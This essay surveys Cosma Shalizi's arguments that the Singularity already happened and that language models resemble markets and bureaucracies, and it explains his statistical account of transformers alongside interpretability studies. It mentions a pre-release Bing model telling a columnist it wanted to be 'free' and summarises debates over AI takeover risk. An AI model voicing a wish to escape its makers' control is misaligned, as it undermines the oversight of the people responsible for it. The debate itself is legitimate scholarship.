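# Cosma Shalizi on the Singularity and on AI as a social technology

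## The claim that the Singularity has already happened

Cosma Rohilla Shalizi is a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He received a doctorate in physics from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2001, with a thesis on complexity and self-organisation. According to his university biography, he then did postdoctoral work at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, and at the University of Michigan, before joining Carnegie Mellon in 2005. His departmental page also lists him as an external professor at Santa Fe. Much of his writing on AI is on his personal website, Bactra, which includes a blog called *Three-Toed Sloth* and many public notebooks on subjects he is trying to understand.

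In debates about AI, Shalizi is known for two connected opinions. He thinks the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and changes life in unpredictable ways, has already happened, and that it was the industrial revolution. He also thinks large language models should be grouped with markets, bureaucracies and library catalogues rather than with minds. A large language model is a statistical model of text, fitted to a very large body of writing. It generates text by repeatedly choosing a next token, a short chunk of text that is often a word or part of one.

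The best-known version of the prediction Shalizi is answering comes from a talk by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than people, causing a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". Many people now attach the same hopes and fears to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

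### The checklist of 2010

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a blog post of a few hundred words, Shalizi (2010) presented a "semi-crank pet notion" that the Singularity "was over by the close of 1918". (In physics, a past light-cone is everything that happened early enough and near enough to have affected us.) He listed the things people expect of the Singularity and marked each one "Check".

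Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, so long-range extrapolation failed even when geniuses attempted it. Human life changed in huge and disorienting ways, down to its ecology, mentality and social organisation. Old limits of space and time fell away. Shalizi gives no examples, but the railway and the telegraph are the obvious ones. Humanity also fused with its machines. He doesn't explain this either, but he presumably means something like the factory hand working at the pace of the loom.

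He has built on the remaining two items ever since. The first is the nineteenth century's creation of "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control", by which he means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. These systems treat people, including the people who make them up, like straw dogs, the ritual figures that worshippers in ancient China threw away after the ceremony. The second is the systems' implacable drive to expand and pull more of the world into themselves.

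Shalizi apologises for the word "drive", but finds "agenda" and "purpose" too anthropomorphic for assemblages that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". A wheat market, for example, can expand without anyone planning it. Farmers, lenders and railway companies each respond to a price, and together they plough up a prairie that none of them set out to destroy.

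The post gives almost no argument for these claims, but the economic historian Brad DeLong supplied some evidence in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He points out that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so economic historians had to cover some 500 years to show any change. After about 1750, economic change became the main historical development. In rich societies, the work that most people used to do (farming, herding, spinning, digging) now occupies a small and shrinking minority. DeLong also thinks the change is only half complete. When he wrote, about 5 percent of the world's people lived in countries with an income above $40,000 a head.

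That is hard to reconcile with an end date of 1918, and Shalizi seems to have dropped the date. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay he wrote with the political scientist Henry Farrell for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, says that the Singularity *began* two centuries ago and treats AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". This claim is easier to defend, but it is a weaker rebuttal, because the largest effects of a process that is still running may be yet to come.

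A bigger gap in the checklist is that Vinge defined the Singularity by its cause, the creation of something more intelligent than people, while Shalizi's items are nearly all effects. Where Shalizi does discuss the new entities, he denies that they are intelligent at all. A reader can therefore accept every item and still hold that what Vinge predicted has not happened.

One upheaval also doesn't rule out another. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics of the Singularity*, agreed that the industrial revolution was "worthy of the name" but drew the opposite lesson, that another jump could follow. For most of the last 7,000 years world output doubled about every 900 years; industry cut the doubling time to about 15 years, a sixtyfold speed-up. Farming had earlier brought a similar change. The hunter-gatherer population doubled perhaps every quarter of a million years,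 and the farming population grew about 250 times as fast. Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely trigger for another jump. A speed-up of 60 to 250 times would make today's economy double every three weeks to three months (Hanson's own figure, a week to a month, is faster than his multipliers give). Two jumps are too few to forecast the size of a third reliably, but they show that a singularity, in the economic sense, can happen more than once. DeLong's response to Shalizi's later work, *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, also describes a series of successive orders, from the classical through mass production to the algorithm.

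### Markets and bureaucracies as older shoggoths

*Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023), a short essay published in *The Economist* in June 2023, brought language models into the argument. It starts from a joke then circulating in the AI industry. In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, shoggoths are shapeless servant monsters that eventually rebel against the aliens who bred them. The meme shows a language model as a shoggoth with many eyes and tentacles, holding up a smiley face. When a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing told a *New York Times* columnist that it wanted to be "free", a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

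Farrell and Shalizi keep the comparison to shoggoths but leave out the rebellion. They argue that we have lived among shoggoths for centuries: the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. (The 2010 post had only the first two.) In *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the essay, Farrell (2023) explains that each system condenses more knowledge than any one mind could hold. A firm that makes car batteries needs to know the price of lithium but nothing about mining. An official who has put a household into a category can tax it without knowing the family. An opinion poll reduces millions of half-formed views to a number that a party can act on. Each system also looks monstrous to the people it harms, such as those who have lost a job because of a price or been put in the wrong category.

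Shalizi (2023), in *On Shoggothim*, the blog post announcing the essay, calls language models "recent and still-minor members" of this family. He also notes an important difference in that the older systems "actually run on human beings" as well as taking in the products of human intelligence.

The linguist Mark Liberman (2023), in *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, called the extension of the metaphor brilliant but wondered why the family should start only two centuries ago. One of his readers suggested religions as much older members. Farrell would presumably answer that the difference is scale, since he says the industrial age fused scattered local markets into one system. But in 2026 Farrell and Shalizi themselves called bureaucracy an ancient technology, so on their own account the nineteenth century enlarged these systems more than it invented them.

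### How a grain grade makes winners and losers

The 2026 essay mostly replaces the monsters with "coarse-graining", a term from the study of complex systems. A coarse-graining is a simplified summary that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest. For example, macaques exchange signals of submission, and the resulting pecking order is a coarse-graining that lets each animal judge whom to fight without remembering every past fight. Prices and census categories are also coarse-grainings.

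Farrell and Shalizi take their best example from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago. A national grain market needed grades so that distant buyers could tell good grain from bad without inspecting it. The grades were crude, but everyone who traded honestly gained from them. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers and stored the crop, gained the most because they could mix grain of different grades.

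Suppose, for example, that first grade means a quality score of 90 or above, and second grade means 80 to 89. One farmer delivers a load that scores 96 and gets the first-grade price. Another delivers an equal load that scores 84 and gets the second-grade price. The elevator owner mixes the two, the mixture scores 90, and all of it sells as first grade. The owner profits because the grade doesn't record how far a load scores above the threshold. Nobody paid the first farmer for the extra six points, which raised the second farmer's grain to first grade.

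Farmers felt robbed but had trouble saying how, because the rigged system looked merely technical. The case is a good example because the same summary that made the trade possible also moved money from one group to another, without a malicious machine or an error.

Other coarse-grainings have done far worse. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets and bureaucracies "slow-AIs" and lists what they have done to people, from the administrative machinery of the Holocaust to the "body count" metrics of the Vietnam War. This is the most persuasive part of the position. If systems with no intelligence or purposes can do that much damage, then showing that a new system lacks both does not show that it is safe, a consequence the position's proponents do not dwell on.

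### Whether the old monsters make the new one less alarming

Farrell takes comfort from the comparison. He writes that once you understand it properly, "you stop worrying about the Singularity", because machine learning will not rise up and overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets and bureaucracies already have. The words "or any less" are an important qualification, since they imply that machine learning could overturn us as much as those institutions have.

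A reader of Liberman's post, signing as Seth, raised the obvious objection that markets and ministries would vanish if humanity did, while people who fear AI have in mind something that would carry on without us. Another reader replied that the metaphor was meant to reject this idea and had not overlooked it. That is probably the right reading of Farrell and Shalizi, but rejecting the idea requires an argument, and the likeness between a language model and a market does not provide one.

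A version of this dispute predates ChatGPT and concerns corporations. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) thought the risk from a Singularity was very small, but said that we already share the world with artificial intelligent agents in the form of companies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, also counted organisations, together with their computers, as intelligences with great power to get what they prefer. Both go further than Shalizi, who denies that such systems are intelligent.

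The fullest reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from superhuman AI. His Arbital page, *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, compares how well companies and individuals do at different tasks. Companies do better at work that splits into many parallel pieces, which is why Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. They gain much less at strategy. A company the size of Microsoft would have played Go in 2010 little better than its strongest player, and Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world, which voted on its moves over the internet. A company also can't think faster than its staff or rewrite their brains, and most of them would balk at a plan that killed them. Software might have none of these limits.

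Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, models part of this numerically in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. He assumes that the quality of each person's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that the company always uses the best idea on offer. On those assumptions, the best of a hundred ideas averages about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165, so ten times the staff adds only 15 points. (Miles quotes lower figures from his simulation, about 125 and 135, which also show diminishing returns.) Even this overstates what a company can do, because someone in charge has to recognise the best idea. Miles illustrates the difficulty with AlphaGo's move 37 in the program's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which a commentator took for a mistake. He adds that companies get through a lot of work but react slowly, which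 is a large part of why governments can control them.

This criticism applies only partly to Shalizi, who never claimed that corporations are superintelligent. It does count against the step from "we have lived with such things before" to "so we can stop worrying", which Yudkowsky's page calls "precedented therefore harmless". But Yudkowsky's list compares companies with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that pursues one goal with total consistency, and Shalizi does not believe that language models pursue goals at all.

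The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had gone further in December 2017, in an essay arguing that the superintelligence Silicon Valley fears is really capitalism. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agreed that both would optimise for one thing and ignore the rest of what people value, but denied that this resemblance showed whether the danger from AI was real. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he observed, but nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion power. Chiang inferred that capitalism is the only real danger because it already exists, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) called a non sequitur. The same objection applies to any argument that there will be no future Singularity because the industrial revolution resembled one.

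### Rising without limit

In a footnote to *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) makes the more technical complaint that people who expect a Singularity have a "bizarre conviction" that a quantity which always increases must go to infinity, or even get there in finite time. He attributes this to mythic thinking, since people who reason this way often know their mathematics perfectly well.

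He is right about the mathematics, and three curves are enough to show it. Start each at x = 1 when t = 0.

- **Logistic growth**, dx/dt = x(1 − x/100), rises for ever and never reaches 100. Early on it is hard to tell from an exponential: at t = 1 it stands at 2.67, where the exponential has 2.72. By t = 10 it has nearly stopped, at about 99.6.
- **Exponential growth**, dx/dt = x, gives x = e^t. It passes every limit eventually (at t = 10 it is about 22,000) but is finite at every moment.
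- **Hyperbolic growth**, dx/dt = x², gives x = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, each tenfold rise taking a tenth as long as the one before. At t = 1 it is infinite.

Only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense, and *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, traces the word to that sense. In a famous example from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted human population growth very well, and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The blog post *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes that they did not expect an infinite number of people; a curve like that is a sign that the pattern of growth has to change.

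*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), supports Shalizi's footnote and gives the general rule. If growth follows dx/dt = f(x), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting value to infinity. For f(x) = x² starting at 1, the integral equals 1. For f(x) = x it diverges, so x never reaches infinity. Growth following dx/dt = x log x, started above 1, is eventually faster than any exponential but stays finite at all times. Ord also shows that when AI systems design their successors, progress cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero.

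But Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects actual infinity, and the case for AI risk requires only systems well above human ability. If x = 1 stands for human level on the logistic curve above, growth slows and levels off near a hundred times its starting value. Whether real AI progress has such a ceiling, and how high it is, is an empirical question that no point about monotone functions can settle. Vinge's definition required only greater-than-human intelligence. The footnote corrects a real mistake, but the case for AI risk doesn't depend on that mistake.

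### The charge of millenarianism

Shalizi's bluntest words on existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, are in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (Shalizi, 2023), a notebook he began in March 2023 to work out how language models function. Under the heading "O You Who Believe in the Resurrection and the Last Day", he calls the believers a "cult" and says he finds it hard to take them seriously enough "to bother refuting" them. He thinks this is obviously one more millenarian movement, the kind that expects the present order to end soon in judgement and transformation. He leaves open whether such hopes appeal because of two thousand years of religious habit or because of something lasting in human nature. He also warns readers of the notebook not to mistake his notes for intellectual authority, so it would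 be unfair to treat the passage as a finished argument.

Shalizi still acknowledges that automated decisions in general, and language models in particular, raise serious ethical and political problems. For example, he asks whether the interface to the library of human knowledge should be a "noisy sampler of the Web", perhaps one adjusted to suit the sensibilities of computer scientists and investors in California.

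The charge is not a reason to think the feared event won't happen, though, because explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Alexander made this point against Chiang, who had explained the fear of AI as tech billionaires projecting their own ruthlessness onto machines. It applies equally to Farrell's remark that such fantasies "tell us more about their authors" than about real problems. Alexander noted that many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and that bad behaviour in Hollywood has no bearing on carbon dioxide. He also disputed Chiang's account of where the fear came from, arguing that it reached Silicon Valley only after philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers and scientists such as Stephen Hawking had taken it up.

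The charge has some force against treating the number and fervour of believers as evidence. If people would embrace a prophecy of the end whatever the evidence, their number and fervour should count for little. Their arguments still need an answer, whatever their emotional appeal. Shalizi has the beginnings of one in his account of what a language model is and why it has no goals to pursue, which doesn't depend on the history of religion.

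## How Shalizi describes language models statistically

Shalizi started his notebook because he couldn't understand *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. He had read it several times and could follow the mathematics, but he couldn't tell what its central step was for until he translated it into statistics he already knew.

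Shalizi treats a language model purely as a set of probabilities for the next symbol, given the symbols so far. Its makers fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the training text most probable. A prompt conditions the model, so the output is a sample from the model's distribution of text that follows the prompt.

### From text to the next token

The notebook's account of how a model produces text runs roughly as follows.

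1. Software cuts the recent text into k tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of S possible tokens.
2. Each token becomes a vector, a list of d numbers learned during training. The model averages in another vector for the token's position. (Why averaging? "Because, that's why," Shalizi writes.)
3. A step called attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of itself and the vectors before it.
4. A small neural network transforms each of the results. Steps 3 and 4 make up one block, and a model stacks many blocks.
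5. The last block's output gives every token s in the vocabulary a score z_s. The probability of choosing s is proportional to exp(βz_s).
6. The program draws a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, drops the oldest token if the context is full, and starts again.

The number β controls how random the output is. Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. With β = 3, the top token gets 95 percent, and with β = 0, each gets a third, whatever the context. Engineers usually quote the inverse, 1/β, and call it the temperature.

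### Attention as kernel smoothing

Step 3 was the one that had baffled him. He recognised it as a method that E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson had proposed independently in 1964. Suppose we have inputs x₁, …, xₙ with known outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and want to guess the output for a new input x₀. A sensible guess is an average of the known outputs that gives more weight to inputs resembling x₀. If a function K(u, v), called a kernel, measures how similar u and v are, the guess is

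ŷ(x₀) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀).

Attention has the same form. Researchers call x₀ the query, the xᵢ the keys and the yᵢ the values, and the kernel is the exponential of a dot product, exp(u·v). For example, if the query is (1, 0), the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the values are 10 and 0, then the dot products are 1 and 0, and the kernel gives e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 0 = 7.3, compared with 5 for a plain average of the values.

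A transformer computes the query, keys and values by multiplying the vectors in the current context by learned matrices, which determine what counts as similar. "Multi-headed" attention does several such smoothings in parallel, with different matrices, and combines the results.

Shalizi credits the first published statement that attention is kernel smoothing to *Transformer Dissection* (2019), by Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and four colleagues, who also used ideas from the kernel literature to improve the attention mechanisms of the time. He objects to the name "attention" because human attention is selective and depends on the person's state, while this procedure gives some weight to every available vector and depends only on similarity. He also finds it humbling that statisticians had used kernel smoothing for decades without getting anything like the results of language models.

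Attention is exactly equivalent to kernel smoothing, but it is only one step in a language model. Ordinary kernel smoothing averages over past observations, while attention averages over the tokens in the current context, and the training text affects the output only through the parameters. A whole model also alternates dozens of these smoothing steps with neural networks that do not compute averages. The title of DeLong's post *They Are Not Brains, They Are Kernel-Smoother Functions* therefore describes only one part of the model.

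### A Markov model of very high order

In a Markov model, the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. A transformer with a maximum context length of k tokens is a Markov model of order k, because anything before those k tokens has no effect on the next one. This follows from the transformer's design, regardless of how well it performs.

The simplest way to build a Markov model is to count what followed each context in the training text. This doesn't work for a large language model because nearly all possible contexts have never occurred. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts has about 4,700 digits. On Shalizi's account, the network adds a very elaborate way of smoothing across contexts, so that the prediction for an unfamiliar context is based on similar ones.

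Markov models of language are old, and students can write one in a first programming course. As far as Shalizi knows, nobody had come close to these results with one before. In his 2025 essay he says that Markov models "of all things" doing all this "still blows my mind", so he does not mean the description dismissively. DeLong reacted similarly to Shalizi's plan for an autumn 2025 course on the subject, writing in *Kernel Smoothing, Cargo Cults, & ChatGPT* that interpolation this good, from such sparse data, "profoundly breaks my brain".

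Shalizi would like to know how much of large language models' success is due to neural networks. To find out, he has proposed building a text generator from the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which stores a dictionary of repeated strings, and giving it as much memory and training text as a large language model. The closest attempt he has found used ordinary gzip, which has far less memory.

The Markov description also implies that the starting text matters less and less as the output grows. In a two-word model where "rain" follows "rain" 90 percent of the time and "sun" follows "sun" 80 percent of the time, the chance of "rain" after ten words is 68 percent starting from "rain" and 65 percent starting from "sun". Both approach two thirds as more words are added. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a language model with a fixed context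 also has a single long-run distribution, whatever the prompt. The main reason is that the sampling formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so any full context can eventually turn into any other.

Shalizi had suspected this. He thinks reading text from that distribution would be interesting, "though perhaps also depressing and/or terrifying", but adds that a model might take impractically long to reach it. The theorem therefore has little bearing on an answer a few pages long, which still depends heavily on its prompt.

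### The even process

Shalizi's favourite example of a process that a finite-order Markov model can't represent is the "even process", which has two states, A and B. In state A, a fair coin toss determines whether the process emits a 0 and stays in A or emits a 1 and moves to B. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. As a result, 1s come in blocks of even length, and 010 never occurs.

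Predicting the process as well as possible takes one bit of memory, which records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. If it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely.

A model limited to the last k symbols can determine this whenever there is a 0 among them. It fails only when all k are 1s, because those symbols don't show where the block began. For even k, such a stretch contains k/2 coin tosses, all of which must come up 1, so its probability is 2^(−k/2). That is about 3 percent at k = 10 and 0.1 percent at k = 20. The model's best estimate is then that a 1 comes next with probability two thirds, when the true probability is either a half or one.

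The error shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. A larger model gets closer by handling more and longer contexts, each as a special case, but it never switches to the one-bit rule that makes the process almost trivial. Shalizi writes "I honestly have no idea" about what this means in practice.

A limited context probably matters little for a model that can take notes. Suppose the model writes "even" or "odd" after each symbol. To update the note, it needs only the previous note and the new symbol, so a very short context is enough to follow the process indefinitely. The model could also keep the note in an outside file. Shalizi's reading list includes a paper by Dale Schuurmans showing that language models with an external memory can carry out any computation, a result Shalizi says doesn't surprise him.

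Every real computer also has a finite memory, and therefore finitely many states, yet a laptop can still do arithmetic. A context of a million tokens holds about two megabytes, which is small for a computer but plenty for many calculations. The even process shows a real limit on a bare transformer predicting a bare sequence, but it doesn't show that a system built around one has any limit that matters in practice.

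### What a perfect predictor has to keep

The even process also illustrates computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that Shalizi helped develop long before he wrote about language models. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and James Crutchfield (2001) group together pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call these groups causal states. In the even process, every past containing a 0 belongs to one of two causal states, depending on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. Everything else about the past is irrelevant to prediction. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, an earlier account of the theory, treats this grouping as the key step, after which accurate prediction is fairly simple.

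The same 2001 paper contains a result that bears on the complaint that language models "only" predict the next word. If a predictor always gives the right probabilities for the next symbol, and its new state depends only on its old state and the latest symbol, then it also gives the right probabilities for the whole sequence of future symbols.

For example, from state A, the even process emits 0 with probability one half and stays in A, so the next two symbols are 00 or 01 with probability one quarter each. It emits 1 with probability one half and moves to B, which must emit another 1, so 11 has probability one half and 10 has probability zero. Longer sequences work the same way, one symbol at a time.

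Shalizi concludes that getting the next symbol right is "a very powerful goal", but the theorem requires perfect prediction. A window of the last k symbols updates in the required way, by dropping the oldest symbol and adding the newest, yet it gives the wrong probabilities after a long run of 1s. Shalizi leaves open whether real language models come close enough to learn the structure behind their data, a question he calls fascinating and important.

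### Belief states inside transformers

That theorem partly motivated *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024). They generated training data from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits visible symbols. An ideal observer can't see the state but can assign a probability to each possible state and update these probabilities after every symbol. The researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply consciousness.

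In the even process, an observer who knows the rules starts by assigning probabilities of 2/3 to state A and 1/3 to state B. After seeing a 1, the observer considers the two states equally likely. A second 1 returns the probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3. The first 0 makes A certain.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. An ideal observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the points the observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the symbols alone, then used linear regression to look for these beliefs in its residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers that each block reads and adds to. They found the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the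 regression on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

The researchers used a harder process, RRXOR, to test whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. RRXOR has 36 belief states, many of which give identical next-symbol predictions. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched differences in next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network kept distinctions that would matter only later, as the theorem suggests a good predictor should. The full geometry of the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined every layer.

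These systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Also, finding beliefs in a network does not prove that the network uses them. Later work has addressed parts of these limitations. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues proposed a theory of how the attention mechanism modifies the ideal observer's updating.

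In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) then examined how a network might handle a world with many parts. They ran five hidden processes at once and merged the outputs into single tokens that didn't indicate how many processes there were. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 11. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training, then used more if the noise was heavy. If this carries over to large models, it would help explain how a vector of a few thousand numbers can represent so much.

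The best evidence that networks use these representations comes from *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026). Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on the joint output of two simple automata that respond to each other, and recovered the beliefs about each from separate parts of the residual stream, with R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief taken from a different sequence. The resulting change in the network's predictions closed about 98 percent of the gap between no effect and the effect the theory required. The method did not work for every process they tried.

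### Accurate orbits, wrong gravity

A different kind of test gave much less favorable results. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions.

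In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The transformer's answers implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. A simple comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

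A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so there is little reason to expect a model trained on orbits to represent it. To allow for this in the test, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test orbit in the extra training. Only the distance then varied, but the formulas were still wrong.

They found something similar with the board game Othello. Their models nearly always chose legal moves, but when learning a new task from a few examples, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This coarse-graining keeps what is needed to predict the next move but loses information needed later. The models had still learned something useful about the board. After further training to predict which colour had more tiles, the transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that had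 never trained on Othello moves.

On a simpler task, tracking a position on a line with five places, the transformer did worse than designs that carry a persistent state from one symbol to the next. It scored 0.48 out of 1 for treating sequences alike when they end in the same place, while the LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78. This result supports Shalizi's hunch that persistent state is a more promising route to learning structure, although the LSTM did worse than the transformer on the same measure in Othello.

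Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a few force values from each of five solar systems and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the trial was small and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the results are weak evidence about those models and even weaker evidence about their successors.

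The two lines of research can be reconciled because they asked different questions. Shai and colleagues asked whether a network contains the information that ideal prediction requires, while Vafa and colleagues asked whether it relies on the true structure when it learns something new. A transformer can predict orbits without a law of gravity, as Kepler did.

Describing a language model as a Markov model means that only the last k tokens can affect the next one, but it doesn't specify what the network computes from them. The belief-state experiments show that the network can compute probabilities for hidden causes, so the "just" in "just a Markov model" is wrong if it means shallow statistics about which words follow which. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the opposite inference, that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The orbit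 experiment counts against that inference.

Shalizi leans towards the sceptical tests. He calls the approach of an earlier paper by Vafa's group one of the most sensible available, and he cites the orbit study in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk given in March (Shalizi 2026). The 2024 belief-state paper was still on his "to read" list in April 2026. He objects that much of this literature can only show that a network has learned something that correlates with the right structure on data like its training data.

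That is a fair criticism of the original regressions. The belief-swapping experiment is harder to dismiss, because changing the beliefs changed the network's predictions, but it also used only the process the network had trained on. A natural next step would be to give these transformers new tasks that depend on the same hidden states, as Vafa and colleagues did with Othello boards.

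## Language models as cultural technologies, and whether they are agents

Shalizi takes his view of language models from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and calls it "Gopnikism". It treats a language model as a cultural technology, meaning one that changes how people pass on what they know, as writing, print and the library catalogue did. He thinks this view would still hold if another design replaced transformers, which may turn out to be only the first design that worked.

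### The argument in *Science*

Gopnik and Shalizi set out the academic version with Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They argue roughly as follows.

1. People learn from other people's experience. Speech, pictures, writing, print, film and internet search each let them learn from more people, further away.
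2. People also depend on institutions that summarise what no single person could know, in the form of prices, election results and official categories.
3. A large model does both jobs. It gives people access to what others have written, and it can reorganise that material, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.
4. We should therefore compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, whose effects we know something about, and not with minds.

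Their example is a job application. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers whose ratings helped tune the model. Shalizi's blog post adds the people who wrote job-hunting handbooks. If the question is about programming, the user is dealing with the people who used to post answers on Stack Overflow.

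Viewing language models as cultural technologies raises questions about who profits from them and how they affect culture. Writers and publishers have always needed each other while disagreeing about money, and a company that owns a large model is in a strong position to profit from other people's writing. Models also tend to be most accurate where training data is plentiful, so they may make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues don't mean to belittle the technology by comparing it to print and markets, since both helped to transform the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

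They describe an intelligent agent as something that can perceive and act on a changing world, build models of that world, revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They say that large models are "fundamentally different" and that scaling current designs with more data and computing power won't change this. Their main evidence is that models make up facts, which they attribute to the models having no conception of truth. They concede that an artificial system could in principle be an agent, since human brains can be, but they thought every existing system was very far from that.

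The first three steps are persuasive, but the fourth doesn't rule out agency. If the applicant asked a secretary to draft the letter instead, the applicant would still be drawing on thousands of earlier writers, because the secretary learned the form from other people's letters. Yet the secretary is plainly an agent, so the source of a letter's contents doesn't settle whether its writer is one. Denying that language models are agents requires separate evidence, and their making things up is weak evidence because people do it too.

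### Feral card catalogues

Shalizi went further in his April 2025 blog post, and told readers not to blame his co-authors for it. He wrote that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that prompting a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He added that models don't even have goals in the sense that a thermostat does, and that they aren't reasoning or planning systems. He called appearances to the contrary "embers of autoregression", meaning leftover effects of training a model to predict the next word. He said that worrying about models becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

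A footnote contains a joke that language models could be said to have one goal, which is to forget the prompt entirely and sample from their long-run distribution for ever. The reasoning is that a Markov model drifts towards that distribution.

A story in the same post counts against him. By January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had designed the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program, but their computer hadn't arrived. So they gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine or held part of the memory, and together they proved the theorems. Shalizi tells the story to show how alike a social organisation and an information-processing system can be. But it also shows that a system can prove a theorem when none of its parts understands the proof. The simplicity of next-token sampling therefore doesn't settle whether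 the whole system can reason.

### Stored intellect

Shalizi replaces the idea of artificial intelligence with a distinction between intelligence and intellect that the historian Jacques Barzun drew in *The House of Intellect* (1959). Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with them, whereas intellect is "intelligence stored up and made into habits of discipline", which a community can hand down. Barzun's example is the alphabet. Inventing it took many acts of intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it easily, while Charlemagne, who was certainly intelligent, never did.

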